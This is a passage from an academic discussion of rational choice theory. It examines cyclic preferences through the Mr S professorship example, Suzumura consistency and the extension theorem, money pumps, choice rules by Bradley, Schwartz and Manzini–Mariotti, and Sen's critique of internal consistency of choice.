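Mr S chooses the full professorship (a) over the associate post (b), the associate post over the assistant post (c), and the assistant post over the full professorship. If the department head then offers him all three, he will violate α whichever one he accepts.

| He accepts from {a, b, c} | α then requires him to accept | But he takes |
|---|---|---|
| a | a from {a, c} | c |
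| b | b from {a, b} | a |
| c | c from {b, c} | b |

Accepting two or three of the posts doesn't help, since each post he accepts breaks α separately.

This argument needs no utility function and no premise that preferences are transitive, but it does need α, which connects the agent's choices from pairs with the choice from all three options. Levy denied such a connection when he objected to Gustafsson's single choice among three contracts, so he would not accept the argument without further support for α.

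If Mr S never faces all three posts together, his choices satisfy α, β and the weak axiom. The weak axiom applies to menus that share at least two options, and no two of his three pairs do. His choices violate Houthakker's stronger axiom, which applies to chains of choices. If he takes a over b and b over c, he must not take c and reject a. Bossert and Suzumura report that, for an arbitrary collection of menus, Houthakker's axiom is the one equivalent to choice by a complete and transitive ranking.

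Someone whose preferences are intransitive but acyclic can satisfy α while violating β. Suppose she has a ≻ b and b ≻ c, is indifferent between a and c, and accepts any option to which she prefers no other. She accepts both a and c from {a, c}, but only a from {a, b, c}, because she prefers b to c. Her choices also satisfy a condition that Sen called γ, which requires that if she accepts an option from each of two menus, she also accepts it from the menu that combines them. Sen proved that choices satisfy both α and γ exactly when they can be generated in this way from complete, acyclic preferences.

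### Between transitivity and acyclicity

In 1976 Suzumura proposed a condition on preferences that is weaker than transitivity but stronger than acyclicity. A person's preferences are Suzumura consistent if no loop of weak preferences contains a strict preference. Acyclicity rules out only loops in which every preference is strict.

| Preferences | Transitive | Suzumura consistent | Acyclic |
|---|---|---|---|
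| a ≻ b, b ≻ c, a ≻ c | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| a ≻ b, b ≻ c, a and c not compared | No | Yes | Yes |
| a ≻ b, b ≻ c, a ~ c | No | No | Yes |
| a ≻ b, b ≻ c, c ≻ a | No | No | No |

The second and third rows differ only in how the person regards a and c. If she has never compared them, no preference leads from c back to a, so there is no loop. If she is indifferent between them, then c ≽ a, which closes a loop containing two strict preferences.

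The coffee drinker who is indifferent between neighbouring cups but prefers the first to the last is not Suzumura consistent either. She could become consistent by leaving neighbouring cups unranked instead of claiming to be indifferent between them.

When preferences are complete, Suzumura consistency is the same as transitivity. Suppose a ≽ b and b ≽ c, but not a ≽ c. By completeness, c ≽ a, and so c ≻ a. This gives the loop a ≽ b, b ≽ c, c ≻ a, which Suzumura consistency forbids. Suzumura consistency is therefore weaker than transitivity only for people who have left some options uncompared.

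### Extending preferences to a full ranking

Suzumura's main result is that a person's preferences have a complete and transitive extension if and only if they are Suzumura consistent. An extension keeps every preference she has and may add more, but it cannot turn a strict preference into indifference.

One direction is easy to prove. If her preferences contain a loop with a strict preference in it, every extension contains the same loop. A transitive ranking can't contain such a loop, so no extension of her preferences is a transitive ranking.

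For the other direction, Bossert and Suzumura build the ranking in two stages:

1. Add every preference that follows from a chain. If x ≽ y and y ≽ z, add x ≽ z, and so on for longer chains. This could turn a strict preference x ≻ y into indifference only if a chain led from y back to x, and Suzumura consistency rules that out.
2. Take two options x and y that are still unranked, and put x above y. Put everything at least as good as x above everything that y is at least as good as. This creates no forbidden loop, because such a loop would need a chain from y to x, and the first stage would then have ranked them. Repeat until no unranked pair is left.

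The second stage must end if there are finitely many options. If there are infinitely many, the proof relies on the axiom of choice, a standard principle of set theory. The second stage is due to Edward Szpilrajn, who showed in 1930 that transitivity is enough to guarantee an extension. Suzumura found the weakest condition that is enough. Bossert, in *Suzumura‐consistent relations*, describes this condition as a clear dividing line for that reason.

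On a finite set, someone is Suzumura consistent exactly when at least one utility function agrees with all her preferences. There may be many such functions, and she need not maximise any of them. This is close to the logician's notion of consistency, because one ranking can agree with all her preferences, much as consistent sentences can all be true together. Mr S's preferences are inconsistent in this sense. Suzumura consistency also requires less than Piper's criteria for a genuine preference, because it allows someone to prefer a to b and b to c without having any preference between a and c.

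Suzumura's theorem states what Mr S would need to have such a ranking, but gives no reason for him to want one. So it does not follow that he should give up a preference.

The theorem also concerns rankings in general, not expected utility. Caradonna and Chambers (2024), in *Revealed Invariant Preference*, show how much further constraints can add. In their example, which we can adapt slightly, a woman decides which fruit to eat today and which of two meal plans, x or y, to follow from tomorrow. She prefers:

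- an apple and then x to a banana and then y
- a banana and then x to an apple and then y
- cherries and then y to a dragonfruit and then x
- a dragonfruit and then y to cherries and then x

The eight options are all different, so her preferences contain no loop, and some complete ranking agrees with them. But suppose she also has to rank the two plans in the same order whichever fruit comes first. If y is at least as good as x, there is a forbidden loop: an apple and x is better than a banana and y, which is at least as good as a banana and x, which is better than an apple and y, which is at least as good as an apple and x. If x is at least as good as y, her last two preferences produce a forbidden loop in the same way.

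The independence axiom is a constraint of the same kind, since it requires a person to rank two lotteries in the same order whatever she mixes them with. Caradonna and Chambers give a general test for whether someone's choices fit a ranking that obeys such constraints. The test looks for a more complicated sort of cycle, and they show that each such cycle yields a formal proof that certain statements cannot all be true. A cycle amounts to a logical contradiction here only because those statements include the requirement that preferences be complete and transitive.

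### Money pumps and options left uncompared

Bossert and Suzumura say that Suzumura consistency is exactly what a person needs to avoid a money pump. They assume that she will swap one option for another whenever she finds the second at least as good. If her preferences contain a loop with a strict preference in it, she will accept every swap around the loop and pay for at least one of them. Suzumura consistency rules out such loops, so no series of these swaps can end with her paying to get back what she had.

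Under this assumption, an agent trades when she is indifferent between two options but not when she cannot compare them. Without the first part, someone with a ≻ b, b ≻ c and a ~ c can protect herself by refusing to swap when she is indifferent. Without the second, Thornley's woman with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, who is Suzumura consistent, could still lose a dollar by swapping one for the other and back. Bossert and Suzumura's agent would make neither swap, because she has not judged what she would get to be at least as good as what she has.

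By the extension theorem, the woman can also protect herself by adopting any complete ranking that agrees with her preferences, such as the egg, then the album, then the egg less a dollar. If she sticks to it, she will never trade down to something she ranks lower. Thornley's policy of remembering what she has turned down also protects her, and it doesn't require her to compare the egg with the album. Mr S can't adopt such a ranking without first dropping one of his preferences.

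### Choosing when some options are unranked

Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality does not require complete preferences, and so does not require transitive ones. Transitivity can force a person to compare two options without an adequate basis for doing so. His example is a teacher who knows her pupils' marks only roughly.

| Pupil | Maths | English |
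|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

A teacher treats two pupils as level in a subject if their ranges overlap. She ranks Ann above Bob because Ann is clearly better at maths and the two are level in English. She ranks Bob and Carol equal because each is clearly better in one subject. Ann and Carol overlap in both subjects, so she leaves them unranked. Transitivity would require her to rank Ann at least as high as Carol. Bradley thinks that she may rank them this way but doesn't have to.

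The example is less convincing if the teacher's rankings are judgments about who is the better pupil. Broome's principles imply that if Ann is better than Bob, and Bob and Carol are equally good, then Ann is better than Carol. The teacher's judgments therefore commit her to ranking Ann above Carol, even if she hasn't drawn that conclusion. She would also do better to leave Bob and Carol unranked, because each being better than the other in one subject does not make them equally good. But Bradley's main point still holds, because the teacher does not contradict herself by leaving Ann and Carol uncompared.

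Bradley then asks whom the teacher may choose for a prize, and compares three rules:

- Optimality: choose someone she ranks at least as high as everyone else.
- Maximality: choose someone to whom she prefers nobody else.
- Strong Maximality: eliminate everyone to whom she prefers somebody else. Then eliminate anyone she ranks equal to a pupil already eliminated, and continue until there is nobody more to remove.

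If Ann and Carol are the only candidates, Optimality allows neither, and Bradley rightly thinks this is too strict. If all three pupils are candidates, Maximality allows both Ann and Carol, but Strong Maximality allows only Ann, because the teacher eliminates Bob and then Carol, whom she ranks equal to Bob.

Each rule requires a different condition on preferences to guarantee that at least one option remains in every finite menu. Maximality requires only acyclicity, while Optimality also requires completeness. Bradley proves that Suzumura consistency is necessary and sufficient for Strong Maximality. The preferences a ≻ b, b ≻ c and a ~ c violate this condition. Strong Maximality eliminates b and c because another option is preferred to each, then eliminates a because the agent is indifferent between a and c, so no option remains.

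Bradley's rule satisfies α but not γ. The teacher may choose Carol when Bob is the only other candidate, or when Ann is, but not when both are candidates. This is hard to defend, because the teacher knows how Carol compares with Bob even when Bob is not a candidate. If that comparison is a reason to choose Ann over Carol when Bob is a candidate, it is also a reason when he is not.

### Rules for choosing from a cycle

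None of Bradley's rules lets Mr S choose a post. In "Rationality and the Myth of the Maximum" (1972), the philosopher Thomas Schwartz proposed a rule that does. He denied that a choice is rational only if the chooser prefers no other option to it. Under his rule, the chooser looks for a set of options such that she prefers nothing outside the set to anything inside it. If no smaller set within it has the same property, she may choose any of its members.

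For Mr S, the smallest such set contains all three posts, so he may take any of them. The set cannot be {a}, because he prefers c to a, or {a, c}, because he prefers b to c. If the head added a fourth post, the rule would exclude it if Mr S liked it less than each of the three, and would allow only that post if he preferred it to each of them. When preferences are complete and transitive, Schwartz's rule gives the same answer as maximising utility.

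The rule breaks α, since Mr S may take b from the full menu but not from {a, b}. Brandt and Harrenstein (2009), in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, suggest replacing α with a similar condition on the whole set of acceptable options. If everything a person accepts from a large menu is also on a smaller one, she must accept exactly the same options from the smaller one. Mr S satisfies this condition because he accepts all three posts from the full menu, and no smaller menu contains all three.

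More seriously, Schwartz's rule can permit a choice that no argument about rank and salary could justify. Suppose the head also offers c⁻, the assistant post at a salary $25 lower. Mr S prefers c to c⁻, c⁻ to a, a to b, and b to c. The four options form a cycle, so the rule lets him take c⁻ when he could have the same post at full salary.

One way to repair the rule is to separate obvious comparisons from the rest. *Preference Structures* (Nishimura and Ok 2018) describes a person by two relations. The first covers the comparisons she finds easy, and is transitive but may be incomplete. The second records her choices from pairs, and is complete but may be intransitive. Mr S finds it easy to compare c with c⁻, since they differ only by $25 in salary. He could first remove any option that is obviously worse than another on the menu, then apply Schwartz's rule to what is left. He would reject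 c⁻ and could still choose any of the three original posts.

#### Choosing in two stages

Economists Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti (2005; final version published 2007) studied another two-step procedure, in which a person uses one criterion to draw up a shortlist and a second to choose from it. Suppose Mr S first strikes out any post that pays at least $1,000 less than another on the menu. He then takes the remaining post with the highest rank.

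| Menu | Shortlist | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Full, associate | Both | Full |
| Associate, assistant | Both | Associate |
| Full, assistant | Assistant | Assistant |
| All three | Associate, assistant | Associate |

Both criteria are transitive, and together they produce his cycle and a definite choice from all three posts. A different pair of criteria could produce the same cycle but lead him to choose another post from the three, so his choices between pairs don't determine his choice from the full set.

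Manzini and Mariotti showed that we can test for two-stage choice in much the same way as for utility maximisation. Their 2007 version, for people who take a single option from each menu, uses two conditions, γ and a weakened form of the weak axiom. The weakened axiom says that someone who takes x from {x, y} and also from a larger menu that includes y does not take y from any menu in between.

A two-stage chooser satisfies the second condition. If she takes x from the larger menu, nothing on that menu eliminates x from the shortlist, so x is also on the shortlist for any menu in between. And because she takes x from {x, y}, x either eliminates y from the shortlist or beats it at the second stage, so she does not take y from the menu in between.

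The procedure is therefore a real alternative to maximising utility, and it cannot justify every pattern of choice. It is less attractive as advice. When all three posts are available, Mr S rules out the full professorship because the assistant post pays $1,000 more, but then turns down the assistant post too. It is hard to see why a higher salary that he will not take should count against the full professorship.

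#### Choices that do not frustrate themselves

*Rational choice* proposes a standard that uses no utility function and permits some cycles. By this standard, a person is rational if no series of decisions could lead her to an outcome she would not have accepted from a list of all the outcomes available at the start. The standard resembles the self-regulation that Ahmed recommended to people facing money pumps.

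Suppose a guest would choose one glass of wine when offered none, one or two, but always takes the larger amount when she has only two options. Her host offers her a first glass and, if she accepts it, a second. She will end up with none or two, even though she could stop at one. Her preferences between pairs are transitive, so we can see the fault only by looking at all three amounts together. By her own standards, she would also have a reason to accept an offer that limited her to one glass. According to *Rational choice*, the consistency standard is persuasive because we can show anyone who violates it that her choices defeat her own aims.

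Anyone who satisfies both α and β meets the standard, but a person can also meet it while violating one or both. Given Mr S's cycle, the standard requires only that he accept at least two of the three posts from the full menu. For any two posts, the head can write two shortlists that together cover all three posts and from which Mr S would take those two. For example, he takes a from {a, b} and c from {a, c}. If he would accept only b from the full menu, asking him to pick one of these shortlists first guarantees that he gets a post he would not have accepted.

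So Mr S fails the test if he chooses in two stages, but he can pass it if he uses Schwartz's rule. Passing doesn't always show that he chose well, however, because the test compares what a person gets with what he would have accepted, even if he accepts too much. If Mr S is willing to accept c⁻ when he could have c, ending up with c⁻ does not frustrate him by this standard.

These standards differ in how far they depart from utility maximisation. On a finite set, they compare as follows.

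| Standard | Relation to utility | Allows Mr S's cycle |
|---|---|---|
| α and β, or the weak axiom | Equivalent to maximising some utility function | No |
| α and γ | Weaker: she takes options to which she prefers no other, and her preferences are acyclic | No |
| Suzumura consistency | Weaker: some utility function agrees with all her preferences, but she may leave options uncompared | No |
| Two-stage choice | No single utility function need fit her choices | Yes |
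| Schwartz's rule | Same as maximising utility if her preferences are complete and transitive, but otherwise not | Yes |
| *Rational choice* | Anyone who maximises utility passes, and so do some people who do not | Yes |

### Sen and the last apple

These tests compare what someone chooses from different menus. Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), his presidential address to the Econometric Society, that no such comparison can by itself show that a person is inconsistent. He called the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused".

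Sen imagines a dinner guest who politely takes nothing from a fruit basket because it holds only one apple. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. Let x be taking nothing, y taking the first apple and z taking the second. She chooses x from {x, y} but y from {x, y, z}. These choices violate α and the weak axiom, but nothing is wrong with how she chooses.

A menu can also give a person information. Bossert and Suzumura quote an example by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, in which a man enters a modest restaurant in a strange city. The waiter offers salmon at $2.50 or steak at $4.00, and the man orders salmon because he doubts the kitchen can cook a good steak. The waiter then returns and says the restaurant also has snails and frogs' legs. The man detests both, but he changes his order to steak because usually only good restaurants serve them.

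Sen's point is strong because choices are not claims, so they cannot contradict each other as beliefs can. Two choices conflict only in relation to something else, such as an aim that both were supposed to serve. The guest wants an apple and wants to be polite, and both of her choices serve those aims.

One reply is that taking the last apple is a different option from taking one of two, so the guest never chooses from two menus that share the option y, and α does not apply. Hudík, in *When x Becomes xү*, observes that choice theorists have no systematic account of when an option stays the same from one menu to another and have relied on intuition instead. Without such an account, we have to know what the guest cares about before we can count her options, so this reply saves α by accepting Sen's point about it.

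Bossert and Suzumura prefer to keep the options as they are and list, for each menu, the ones that the guest's norms forbid. She is consistent if some ranking puts what she chooses at least as high as everything else the norms permit. If she ranks the two apples equally and both above taking nothing, and politeness forbids her to take the last one, her choices pass this test. Nicholas Baigent and Wulf Gaertner had earlier built one such norm into a rule under which a person never takes the single best option but may take one of several tied for best.

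This method lets economists keep testing choices, but only if they have independent evidence of the norms. If we could assume that a norm forbids whatever a person rejects, every pattern of choice would pass. Dreier's answer to unlimited redescription applies here too, because we can ask the guest whether she would have taken the apple if nobody had minded. To explain why the diner changed his order, however, we need to know what he believed about the restaurant, since norms do not explain it.

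Sen's objection weakens the argument against Mr S from α but does not defeat it. If Mr S takes the associate post from the full menu, although he prefers the full professorship to it, we should first look for an explanation like the guest's or the diner's. As Davidson and colleagues describe the case, there isn't one. The third contract doesn't make it rude to take a professorship or tell him anything new about the job, and he cares only about rank and salary. If he aims to take a post he judges at least as good as the others, no choice from the full menu can achieve that aim. The fault then lies in his judgments about the posts, which he held before he made any choice.
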